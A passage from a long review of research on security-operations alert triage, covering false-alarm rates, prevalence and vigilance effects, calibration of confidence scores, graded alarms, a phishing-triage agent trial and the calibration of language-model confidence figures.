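The 86% group's actual precision had a median of 0.33 and a mean of 0.42, so the change in the queue is enough to explain the fall without any change in judgement. The estimate is rough, because averages of ratios do not combine exactly. The 50% group's mean precision suggests that they escalated about 20% of false alarms. At that rate, the 86% group's precision would be 0.39, which is still close to the actual figures.

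The same method suggests that the 86% group escalated about 69% of attacks and 23% of false alarms, both lower than the 50% group's figures. Layman and Roden say that the 86% group tended to escalate more false alarms. It did escalate a larger number (about 10 against 7), but at a lower rate. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.4 for the 50% group and 1.2 for the 86% group, which also had a slightly higher cutoff for escalating. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but they don't suggest that people escalated indiscriminately because most of their alerts were false.

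One participant in the 86% group did report escalating many doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". That may have been sensible. To match the 50% group's precision, the 86% group would have had to escalate only about 3% of its false alarms without missing any more attacks. Students with an hour's experience had little chance of doing that, and the escalation rule in the previous section wouldn't require it if a missed attack were harmful enough.

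The fall in precision still matters to the Tier 2 analysts who receive the cases. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 10 real attacks, people who escalated 78% of attacks and 28% of false alarms would pass on about 8 attacks and 277 false alarms, a precision of under 3%. But precision is this low mainly because attacks are rare, so a manager who responded by retraining the Tier 1 analysts would probably be addressing the wrong problem. Comparing two analysts on precision would also be unfair if one covers a noisier sensor. The fractions of attacks and of false alarms that an analyst escalates are better measures of judgement, provided that someone can establish which alerts were real attacks.

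### Doubts about the longer time and the missed attacks

The mix of false alarms and real attacks is a less convincing explanation for the extra time. The 50% group averaged 15.6 seconds per alert and the 86% group 21.4. The mix alone could produce that gap only if both groups took about 24 seconds on each false alarm and under 8 on each real attack. False alarms may take longer, but three times as long seems too much. Layman and Roden suggest that participants who saw few attacks never formed a clear idea of what an attack looked like, and so spent longer on doubtful cases.

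Another possible explanation is that the two groups contained different sorts of people. The 2023 paper describes random assignment, but Roden (2019), in the master's thesis that first reported the experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, writes that he mistakenly put a whole class of 20 students in the 50% group. Most of the people who had volunteered individually ended up in the other group, and volunteers averaged 23.6 minutes on the task, much longer than the students who took part in class. If all 11 volunteers were in the 86% group, its remaining members averaged about 16 minutes, against 14 for the 50% group. In that case, having keener people in the 86% group could explain more than half of the gap.

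Which group missed a larger share of attacks depends on how the researchers classified a few alerts. In the thesis, Roden counted only 2 of the noisier group's 50 alerts as real, a false-alarm share of 96%. That group's mean sensitivity was then 0.98, against 0.84 for the other group. The 2023 paper counts 7 as real, which puts the noisier group lower, at 0.69 against 0.78. The experiment was the same, so five alerts must have changed category. The averages imply that the noisier group escalated these five a little more than half the time, which suggests that they were hard to judge.

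Some of the 50% group's alerts probably changed category too, because its average sensitivity and precision also differ between the thesis and the paper. If so, its real false-alarm share was somewhat below the stated 50%. That would still not show that judgement collapsed in the noisier group, since the thesis shows the same pattern in precision. Applying the 50% group's original escalation rates to 2 attacks and 48 false alarms predicts a precision of 0.10, but the noisier group achieved 0.17.

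Based on the original count, Roden, who had worked as a security analyst at the university, suggested that people who see mostly false alarms learn what normal activity looks like, so an attack stands out. This could happen in a working centre, but the experiment gives it little support because each person in the noisier group saw only two attacks by that count, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious.

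Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, released the web platform and its 73 alerts, so other researchers can check or extend the work. They adapted the alerts from actual ones at the university. The paper gives totals of 30 real and 43 false alerts, but its list of scenarios adds up to 25 and 48. Some alerts also need rewriting. On at least one, weak performers were right more often than strong performers, and the 50% group did badly on four of the mobile-phone cases, perhaps because the line explaining them was near the end of the playbook.

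### When attacks are rare

People tend to miss more of the things they seldom see, which is called the prevalence effect. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested it in 2018 on email attacks. As Roden describes it, 30 people each checked 300 emails at their own pace, and attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails, depending on the group. Everyone had first practised on 20 emails, half of them attacks, and had to catch at least 80% of those attacks to continue.

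Detection got worse as attacks became rarer, with the clearest drop in the 1% group. That group was also the slowest, which gives some support to the idea that the Wilmington task took longer because attacks were scarce. But each person in the 1% group saw only about three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the result for very rare attacks is based on roughly 30 attack emails. The training may have reduced detection further by leading people to expect half the emails to be attacks.

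Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that people can become worse at recognising phishing when it is rare. Phishing emails try to trick the reader, for example into giving up a password. In another of their three experiments, a heavier email load reduced accuracy when half the messages were phishing. Detection was close to chance throughout, yet participants were overconfident. Because the participants were ordinary email users who could barely do the task, these results are a poor guide to how much worse a trained analyst would perform when attacks become rare.

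Signal detection theory implies that an analyst should require stronger evidence before treating an alert as an attack when attacks become rarer. Some of the increase in the miss rate may therefore be a reasonable response to the lower base rate rather than a failure of attention.

AI tools could weaken or strengthen the prevalence effect. A filter that removes harmless alerts makes attacks a larger share of what the analyst sees, which should help her notice them. A tool that automatically blocks the easy attacks leaves her with a queue in which attacks are rarer and harder to recognise. A centre that adopted both could not predict the net effect from these experiments.

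### Forty minutes on watch

*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment, sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, on how long people can stay attentive. The 24 volunteers came from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base and the surrounding area. For 40 minutes without a break, they watched two columns of internet addresses and port numbers (which identify the service a connection uses). At each update, they had three seconds to press a key if the new top entry in a column exactly matched one below it.

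The researchers varied the share of updates that contained a match and the speed of the display. Six people worked under each combination.

| Matches and speed | First 10 minutes | Last 10 minutes | Average over the watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% matches, 8 updates a minute | 96% caught | 80% | 89% |
| 20% matches, 16 updates a minute | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| 5% matches, 8 updates a minute | 88% | 75% | 89% |
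| 5% matches, 16 updates a minute | 60% | 44% | 56% |

Display speed had the largest effect. Rarity seemed to matter mainly when the display was fast, although this interaction fell just short of statistical significance with so few participants. Across all four conditions combined, detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then fell to 69%. It didn't decline at all among people who saw frequent matches on the fast display. The individual percentages are imprecise, because each person in the slow condition with rare matches had only four to find in each ten minutes.

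Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts because of this decline. That might suit someone watching a moving display for passing events. An alert in a SOC queue normally stays there until somebody opens it, so a three-second lapse of attention doesn't lose it. Analysts also change tasks, read logs and talk to colleagues. In a panel discussion published as *Addressing Human Factors Gaps in Cyber Defense* (Vieane, Funke and colleagues, 2016), the psychologist Christopher Wickens called cyber defence far more complex than a single vigilance task. He was more concerned about the harm from switching between screens, hypotheses and interruptions.

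The study is more useful for understanding attackers who try to wear analysts down. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which an attacker floods a network with activity that detectors will flag but a person can easily dismiss. This would make real attacks proportionally rarer and speed up the work, the combination under which volunteers caught only 56% of attacks. The volunteers couldn't slow the display, but SOC analysts working from a queue can fall behind, so a flood might leave alerts uninvestigated rather than cause analysts to miss attacks in the alerts they check.

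Perceived workload is an unreliable sign of poor performance. Participants in the fast condition rated their workload higher, at 60 out of 100 against 48, but making matches rarer had no significant effect on the ratings. The two Wilmington groups also gave similar ratings. In a doctoral dissertation that used simulations of driving, cyberattack and battlefield decisions, Sawyer (2015) found that more frequent targets increased both accuracy and perceived workload. An analyst who feels comfortable on a quiet shift may be missing more than a colleague who feels busy.

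### What people learn from the mix they train on

The share of attacks people see in training can matter even when they later do the same task. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012), Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained 20 people on sets of events in which 12% were threats and 18 people on sets in which 52% were. Each trial had 25 events, with a new one every four seconds. After ten training trials, both groups took the same test, in which 32% of events were threats.

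People whose training events were 52% threats caught 81% of the threats in the test, while those whose training events were 12% threats caught 37%. The first group also flagged 8% of harmless events, compared with 4% for the second, but that difference was not significant. Layman and Roden summarise the study as showing fewer false alarms after training with more threats, but the test results don't support this.

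The gap was partly due to willingness to flag an event, but the people who saw more threats had also learned more. Their d′, calculated from the averages, was about 2.3, against 1.4 for the others. Participants had to discover for themselves the researchers' definition of a threat, which was an event that came from a user outside the company and had an alert attached. The explanations they wrote after each trial suggest that people who saw many threats most often relied on where the user was and whether there was an alert. Those who saw few seldom mentioned the alert and often relied on the word "malicious" in the event description, which was not a dependable clue.

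Training ranges that contain plenty of attacks are therefore well justified, since people can't learn a pattern from examples they never see. It is less clear how such training affects a person's cutoff for flagging events in a real queue. Dutt and colleagues fitted a simple mathematical model to their results and used it to predict how people would perform when only 4% of events are threats, a condition they did not test on anyone. The model predicted that people trained on many threats would catch 76% of them and flag 16% of harmless events, while people trained on few would catch 46% and flag 4%. At those rates, only about one in six events flagged by the first group would be a threat, compared with about one in three for the second.

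Feedback also affects what people learn. Dutt and colleagues told participants how many threats they had caught and missed in each trial, but not which ones. In *Training for the unknown*, detailed feedback helped people learn faster and detect familiar attacks better than numerical summaries did, but people who had received only summaries did better on a novel attack. The researchers think unfamiliar situations made people examine the evidence more closely, while familiar ones led them to stop searching early. This is a reason to test defence trainees on attacks unlike those they practised on, since an intelligence service may use a method that no exercise has included.

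### General skill and knowledge of one's own network

In 2015, Noam Ben-Asher and Cleotilde Gonzalez tested how much general expertise helps. According to Roden, participants, from novices to experts, watched sequences of 20 network events on a simplified IDS, with a new event every ten seconds, and decided whether each sequence was an attack. There were four kinds of attack, such as stealing data or defacing a website, and one sequence with no attack.

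*Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* found that people with more security knowledge were better at picking out malicious events and less likely to flag harmless ones. Experts were also more likely to be able to describe the kind of attack they had seen. But the paper concluded that knowing the particular network was especially important for accurately judging whether an attack was under way.

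That conclusion fits the supply sergeant's login, where the deciding fact was an exercise at another base, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiment used a questionnaire to sort people by their general knowledge of security and networks, and it ran on a simulated network. It therefore seems to have shown where general knowledge stopped helping, without comparing people who knew the network with equally skilled people who didn't. A defence centre could make that comparison when a new rotation arrives, by giving old and new staff the same past alerts.

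### Why the experiments disagree about missed attacks

Three of the experiments found that people caught a smaller share of attacks when attacks were rarer, or had been rarer in training. The Wilmington experiment found no significant difference. The experiments' conditions differed enough to explain much of this disagreement.

| Experiment | Attacks as a share of items | Attacks each person judged | Time allowed | Attacks caught |
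| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layman and Roden | 50% or 14% | 25 or 7 | No limit | 78% or 69%, not a significant difference |
| Sawyer and Hancock | 20%, 5% or 1% | About 60, 15 or 3 | No limit | Fewest at 1% |
| Dutt and colleagues | 32% for everyone, after training on 52% or 12% | 8 in the test | A new event every 4 seconds | 81% or 37% |
| Sawyer and colleagues | 20% or 5% | 64 to 128, or 16 to 32 | 3 seconds to respond | 83% or 72% |

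Layman and Roden point out that a 14% share of attacks may not be rare enough to have an effect. That would explain the contrast with the email experiment, where the drop was clear only at 1%, but not why the other two studies found effects at 5% and 12%. Time pressure and the need to learn are more likely reasons for those effects. Participants in Wilmington could take as long as they liked and keep the playbook open, so they didn't have to remember what an attack looked like. If this is right, written guidance on each type of alert could protect analysts from some of the effects of rarity, which would be worth testing directly.

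The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Average sensitivity was 9 percentage points lower in the group with fewer attacks, which could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. With only 7 attacks per person, one missed attack lowers an individual's sensitivity by 14 points. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that false alarms don't cause missed attacks. The email study also doesn't show how many attacks a defence analyst would miss if attacks were equally rare, because an analyst starts from something a detector has already flagged.

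### From an hour in a laboratory to months on shift

The experiment in Wilmington can't show whether a high share of false alarms weakens analysts' responses over months. Participants saw one type of alert, got no feedback and had no history with the system, and an hour is too short to learn that a type of alert is nearly always wrong. A SOC analyst who has closed the same alert hundreds of times, and has annoyed Tier 2 by escalating it, has reasons to doubt it that no participant had.

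The students also faced no consequences for escalating an alert needlessly. They received course credit or entry to a prize draw however well they performed, and their mistakes did not take up a senior analyst's time. This probably made them more willing to escalate than analysts on shift. In a military centre, the pressure to avoid needless escalations could be much stronger, but so is the pressure not to miss an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

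Both groups had 50 alerts, so the experiment tested the effect of the false-alarm share without changing the size of the queue. This is good design, but in a working centre the two usually rise together, because a badly tuned detector adds false alarms to the attacks it already finds. Overload and neglected alerts may then do more damage than the higher share of false alarms. Vieane and colleagues also list long shifts, serious staff shortages and slow bureaucracy among the strains on military cyber defenders, who often leave for better-paid and possibly less stressful private work. The experiment, run with a class of students in a computer lab, included none of these strains.

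The experiment offers almost no evidence about professionals. Only one of the 52 participants answered all seven of Roden's basic networking questions correctly, and Roden classed only two as having cybersecurity experience. Those two averaged 0.77 for precision, but both were in the 50% group, which averaged 0.75 in the thesis. Most of their apparent advantage therefore came from the alerts they received, though Roden took it as a sign that experience helps. Layman and Roden reasonably reply that many centres give triage to novices, but even a novice analyst does the job every day and can ask a colleague.

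Alerts from learned models may also give people less to check. An impossible-travel alert uses a rule that anyone can test against a table of journey times. Layman and Roden cite earlier experiments with other alarm systems in which people who couldn't verify alarms tended to either obey all of them or ignore all of them. People told that a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. Under the escalation rule, identical alarms with no further evidence should all get the same response, so responding to half of them is a mistake, whatever the consequences of a miss or a false alarm. An anomaly score with a vague reason could put analysts in the same position, but the Wilmington results can't show whether it does.

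Attacks are hard to make realistically rare in a laboratory. If 1% of alerts are real, a participant needs 2,000 alerts to see 20 attacks, and at 21 seconds each that takes almost 12 hours. A working centre could collect the same data over several months by placing test alerts in the normal queue. Sawyer and colleagues suggest using artificial signals to keep detection up when real attacks are rare, but they warn that these also lead people to raise more false alarms. A centre would have to track both effects, and adding enough test alerts to measure performance well might itself change performance.

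## Simulations and experiments on confidence scores

The people who reviewed alerts in Wilmington had to judge for themselves how suspicious each one was. Many security tools help by attaching a number to the alert, such as the 87 out of 100 on the supply sergeant's login. Analysts need to know what the number measures to use it properly, and tools use similar numbers for very different things.

| What the tool displays | What "90" means | What the analyst still doesn't know |
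| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw model score | The alert is high on the model's own scale | The chance of an attack |
| Calibrated probability | About 90% of past alerts with this score were attacks | Whether attacks are as common on her network |
| Confidence in a verdict | The verdict, "malicious" or "benign", has a 90% chance of being right | How the tool arrived at the figure |
| Severity | This kind of attack could do great harm | The chance of an attack |
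| Rank | The alert scored higher than 90% of the others | Whether any of them is an attack |

Confusing these meanings can reverse a decision. If a tool labels an alert "benign" with an accurate 90% confidence, there is still a 10% chance of an attack. In a centre where a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a needless investigation, analysts should escalate any alert with more than a 9.1% chance of being an attack, including this one. Ranks are also misleading, because a tenth of the alerts rank above 90 even on a day with no attacks.

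### Measuring and repairing calibration

To check whether scores are calibrated, an engineer takes past alerts with known outcomes, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with its share of real attacks. A reliability diagram plots the share of real attacks against the average score. Calibrated scores fall on the diagonal, and scores that overstate the chance of an attack fall below it.

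Suppose a model gave 800 past alerts a score of 10%, and 4% of them were attacks. It gave another 200 alerts a score of 90%, and 70% of them were attacks. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8 percentage points

This measure can make a poor model look accurate when attacks are rare. If one alert in 100 is real, a model that scores every alert at 0% has an error of only one percentage point, even though its scores can't help analysts tell real alerts from false ones.

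Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe the common repairs, which convert a finished model's scores into probabilities without retraining it. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes:

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The engineer has to estimate only two numbers, a and b, but the result will be poor if the model's errors don't follow that shape. Isotonic regression fits a staircase-shaped curve that never falls. It can correct any distortion that leaves the scores in the right order, but it is more likely to fit random variation in the data.

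On a set of Australian weather records, isotonic regression cut a neural network's calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8, while Platt scaling cut it to 3.8. About 80% of the forecasts were correct with or without calibration. Calibration brings a model's confidence scores closer to how often it is right, but it doesn't make the model much better at telling rain from dry weather, or attacks from harmless logins.

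A SOC would have more trouble than a weather service in getting the outcomes. A weather service can observe whether it rained, but a closed ticket records only what an analyst decided. If the analyst wrongly closed an attack, the engineer will fit the curve to that mistake. Alerts that nobody investigated have no recorded outcome, and a centre with ten real attacks a week will have very few in each score group.

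Calibration is also a property of groups of alerts rather than single alerts. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that a well-calibrated model can give the same 70% confidence to an easy case and a hard one. Confidence scores for login alerts could be right on average over a year and still be far too high in the week a brigade deploys.

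### The same score on another network

A probability that is accurate on one network can be far too high on another where attacks are rarer. Suppose an engineer calibrates a detector on data in which half the cases are attacks. A score of 90% then means that the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. Since the odds were even before considering the detector's evidence, that evidence must be nine times as likely under an attack as under harmless activity.

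Now a centre installs the detector on a network where one event in 1,000 is an attack. The odds before the evidence are 1 to 999, so the same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The screen still shows 90%. The general correction is:

correct odds = displayed odds × (local odds of attack ÷ odds of attack in the calibration data)

A true 90% probability of attack on this network would require evidence about 9,000 times as likely under an attack as without one, and the uncorrected screen would show that evidence as 99.99%. The local odds have to match the type of event the model scores. If the model scores only alerts that another detector has already raised, and 1.9% of those are real, a displayed 90% would mean a true probability of about 15%, provided the two detectors don't rely on the same evidence.

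Public benchmarks contain a far higher share of attacks than working networks do. In CICIDS2017, a widely used set of recorded traffic, about 83% of the traffic is normal, according to *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026). A 90% confidence score calibrated on that mix would correspond to about a 4% chance of an attack on a network with one attack per 1,000 events. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, and warns against treating its precision figures as estimates for a live network.

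*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of space launchers, describes this failure in practice. A classifier's probabilities became badly wrong on test data with a different share of faults. When the researchers removed one group of flights, which restored the original share, the probabilities were accurate again.

The correction assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same as they did in the calibration data, so it can't help with an intruder whose method the benchmark never included. Even so, a vendor who shows operators a percentage should state the mix of events behind it. A display such as "9 of the last 1,000 alerts with this score were attacks" would be harder to misread, if the centre had the records to support it.

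*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), written at Cisco, ties each score to a fixed false-positive rate instead of a probability, because attacks change quickly and harmless activity changes slowly. For example, a given score might always mean that 0.1% of harmless events score at least that high, even after engineers retrain the model. In a test on held-out data, the actual rate was within 2.3% of that 0.1% target. The score's meaning doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but the analyst has to supply that base rate herself to estimate how likely an alert is to be a real attack.

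### A simulation with no analysts in it

In January 2026 Chowdhury and Tanvir published a simulation of how confidence displays might affect triage. They treated each record in the test portion of UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion detection dataset, as one alert. Two standard classifiers scored the records: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They then compared three "interface conditions":

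- In the baseline condition, the simulated analyst sees only a label and escalates when the raw score is at least 50%.
- In the "misaligned" condition, she sees the raw score and escalates at 70%.
- In the "aligned" condition, she sees a calibrated probability and a recommendation to escalate at 9.1%, and she follows it.

The penalty is 10 points for missing an attack and 1 point for a needless escalation. The last column below shows the recalculated penalty for a network where attacks are 1,000 times rarer but everything else is the same.

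| Classifier and condition | Missed attacks | Needless escalations | Cost | Cost if attacks were 1,000 times rarer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 | 13,196 |
| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 | 9,610 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 | 20,419 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 | 12,308 |
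| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 | 7,956 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 | 18,008 |

No people took part, so these results can't show that a raw score misleads anyone. The simulated analyst misses more attacks in the misaligned condition because Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that an analyst who saw the score would wait for 70%. The baseline applies a 50% cutoff to the same scores, and raising a cutoff can never reduce misses. With the random forest, the higher cutoff adds only 109 misses and slightly lowers the total cost, yet the paper describes the misaligned display as worse for both classifiers.

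The aligned condition changes the calibration and the cutoff together, so the results don't show how much calibration contributed. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 9.1% would by itself remove many misses. The condition also has a safety rule that escalates "high uncertainty" alerts, defined as those between 45% and 55%, even if they fall below the cutoff. These alerts are all above the 9.1% cutoff, so the rule never has any effect.

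The larger problem is that the results depend on how common attacks are. With logistic regression, the aligned rule catches 21,407 more attacks than the baseline for 7,437 more needless escalations, which is an excellent trade-off. If attacks were 1,000 times rarer, the same change would catch only about 21 more attacks for the same 7,437 escalations. Weighing missed attacks against needless escalations, the misaligned rule would then be the best of the three and the aligned rule the worst. An engineer could fix this by recalibrating for the local base rate, after which the 9.1% rule would escalate far fewer alerts. A defence centre that copied the published setup without recalibrating could flood its Tier 2 analysts with needless escalations.

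Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts under all three displays, but left it for future work. Until someone runs the study, the simulation mainly illustrates the escalation rule.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Long before security tools displayed percentages, psychologists tested "likelihood alarms", which have several levels instead of a single on/off signal, such as a yellow warning for a possible problem and a red alarm for a probable one. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while checking a set of four numbers for a signal. They found that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily demanding more attention.

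*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and simple alarms in a simulated workplace with two tasks. With a simple alarm that was right 43% of the time, participants responded to about 70% of alarms. The graded system gave both alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and warnings, which were right 29% of the time. Participants responded to 99% of these alarms and 31% of the warnings. They also trusted the graded system more.

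In a follow-up study, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk put 44 students in charge of quality control at an imaginary chemical plant. Each alarm system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. Students had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to send a container for repair.

| System | Alerts that students acted on |
| --- | --- |
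| On/off | 38 of 68 alarms (43% real) |
| Three-stage | 16 of 16 red (88% real), 12 of 52 yellow (29% real) |
| Four-stage | 16 of 16 red (88% real), 12 of 18 amber (50% real), 1 of 34 yellow (18% real) |

Students who used either graded system made fewer needless repairs, but they didn't miss significantly fewer faulty containers. About six of the 34 yellow alerts in the four-stage system were real, and students ignored nearly all of them.

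Ignoring the yellow alerts was correct in this experiment because a missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points. When both errors are equally bad, people should act only if a problem is more likely than not. In a SOC where a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a needless escalation, an analyst should escalate all three colours, including the yellow alerts that are real only 18% of the time. A designer who borrows traffic-light bands from industry may teach analysts to dismiss alerts they should escalate. Designers should set the bands according to how bad each error is for the centre, rather than at round numbers such as 50%.

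Extra levels may also be unnecessary. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) found that a plain on/off alarm with a stricter threshold improved people's ability to tell real problems from false ones, as the four-stage system did. People using it also missed the fewest problems of any group tested, even though the alarm itself missed more of them. They apparently made up for this by responding to more of the alarms they got. A stricter threshold would be riskier in a SOC, where nobody may look at an event that triggers no alert.

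### Matching responses to reliability

Probability matching is the habit of responding to a share of alarms that roughly equals the share that are real. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task interrupted by alarms of varying reliability. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, and the rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

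Matching makes people less accurate than they could be. If 75% of alarms are real and a person responds to a random 75% of them, she is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and misses a quarter of the real events that the system flagged. If she responded to every alarm, she would be right 75% of the time and miss none of those events.

Group averages can make matching look more common than it is. In the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students received alarms that were real between 10% and 90% of the time. The average response rate rose with reliability, much as matching would predict. But 35 of the students followed an all-or-nothing strategy, and the averages combined those who responded to nearly every alarm with those who ignored nearly every alarm. Similarly, if a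 SOC team opens half of its low-confidence alerts, each analyst might be opening half, or some might be opening all of them and others none.

In later experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other data, and that they kept checking even when it took more effort. But a heavier workload changed how people responded to alarms. SOC analysts can usually check an alert in the logs, so they may behave more like the participants who could check, at least when their workload is light. Wiczorek and Manzey got the best overall results by combining graded alarms with a way to check them. Checking on/off alarms took so much attention that people did worse at their other task, but this didn't happen with graded alarms.

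### What people do with an AI's percentage

Experiments that show people an AI's confidence have had mixed results. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people trust a model when trust was warranted, but didn't by themselves improve the decisions that people and the model made together. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason for this kind of result: people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score is a cue for an analyst to use her own judgement, which helps only if she has information that the model lacks, such as where the sergeant is this week.

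Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration affects the people who use a model's figures. They showed 150 people rain forecasts and 175 people predictions about whether borrowers would repay loans. People who saw calibrated figures trusted the model no more than those who saw uncalibrated ones, and their choices followed the figures no more closely. But the uncalibrated figures were only 6 to 9 points out on average, which would be hard to notice in 20 forecasts. Showing people 90% when the correct figure is 0.9% would be a much stronger test.

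People's choices followed the figures more closely when the researchers distorted the figures to offset a known tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Such distortion would be dangerous in a centre with written escalation thresholds. Under the researchers' formula, a 1% chance of attack would appear as about 0.15%, and an analyst who followed a 1% threshold would close an alert that she should escalate.

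People can learn to correct a misleading confidence score if they find out quickly whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified which colour of moving dots was more numerous. The two colours were equal in number, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

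| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

Participants adapted well to scores that were consistently too high or too low, but when the scores were reversed, 44% failed to adapt. The conditions made learning unusually easy, because the AI was wrong half the time and a perfect observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the scores alone. A SOC analyst gets slower and more one-sided feedback. Tier 2 may tell her that an escalation was unnecessary, but usually nobody tells her that an alert she closed was an attack. She could therefore learn to discount scores that are too high and never discover that others are too low.

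An AI's confidence can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence only about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that displayed confidence barely predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer.

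### A trial with professional security analysts

The closest evidence on professionals comes from a Microsoft trial of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company to sort real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email, and had been told that its "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95%.

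Those figures were accurate for the emails each person saw. The agent marked five of the 25 emails as malicious, one of which was harmless, and 20 as not malicious, one of which was an attack. Bono created the second error by replacing the correct verdict and justification with false ones.

| Email | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, and the agent said so: judged correctly | 86% | 65% |
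| Attack that the agent called not malicious: missed | 46% | 17% |
| Attack, and the agent said so: judged correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless email that the agent called malicious: judged wrongly | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Analysts largely used their own judgement on emails that the agent labelled malicious. When the agent labelled an attack harmless, they were almost three times as likely to miss it as analysts without AI.

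Some of those misses may have been reasonable. The analysts earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email, so in theory they should have called an email malicious only if its chance of being an attack was at least 20%. If a "not malicious" verdict is right 95% of the time, that chance is 5%, so an analyst who found the email itself ambiguous had good reason to accept the verdict.

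On the 20 emails marked not malicious, the agent prevented about four false escalations per analyst but caused about 0.3 extra missed attacks. It therefore did more harm than good on those emails if a missed attack was more than about 14 times as bad as a needless escalation. Many defence centres would probably put the ratio higher.

Bono concludes instead that the agent may as well close the emails it judges "not malicious", since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and there is little benefit in showing them the emails. Closing them saves a lot of time, but then nobody catches the agent's mistakes. Analysts who saw the planted attacks still caught 54% of them. The trial can't isolate the effect of the accuracy figures, because everyone who saw verdicts also saw the figures and the justifications. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), discussed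 with the experiments on explanations, includes a display that shows only confidence.

### Confidence figures from language models

A language model that adds "confidence: 0.9" to its verdict normally generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people sound when they are sure, but not how often they are right when they sound that way. The figure may still be useful, but someone has to compare it with outcomes first.

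*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to give the probability that each of their answers was right. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% each time scores 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than the guesser would, and the worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's newer but smaller models. A centre therefore can't assume that an upgrade, or a cheaper version of the same product, will be as well calibrated as the model it replaces.

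*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In November 2026 Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems and then had it try. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. When a problem it had resolved was paired with one it hadn't, the resolved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Such estimates can therefore help rank alerts in a queue even when they are too inaccurate to use as probabilities.

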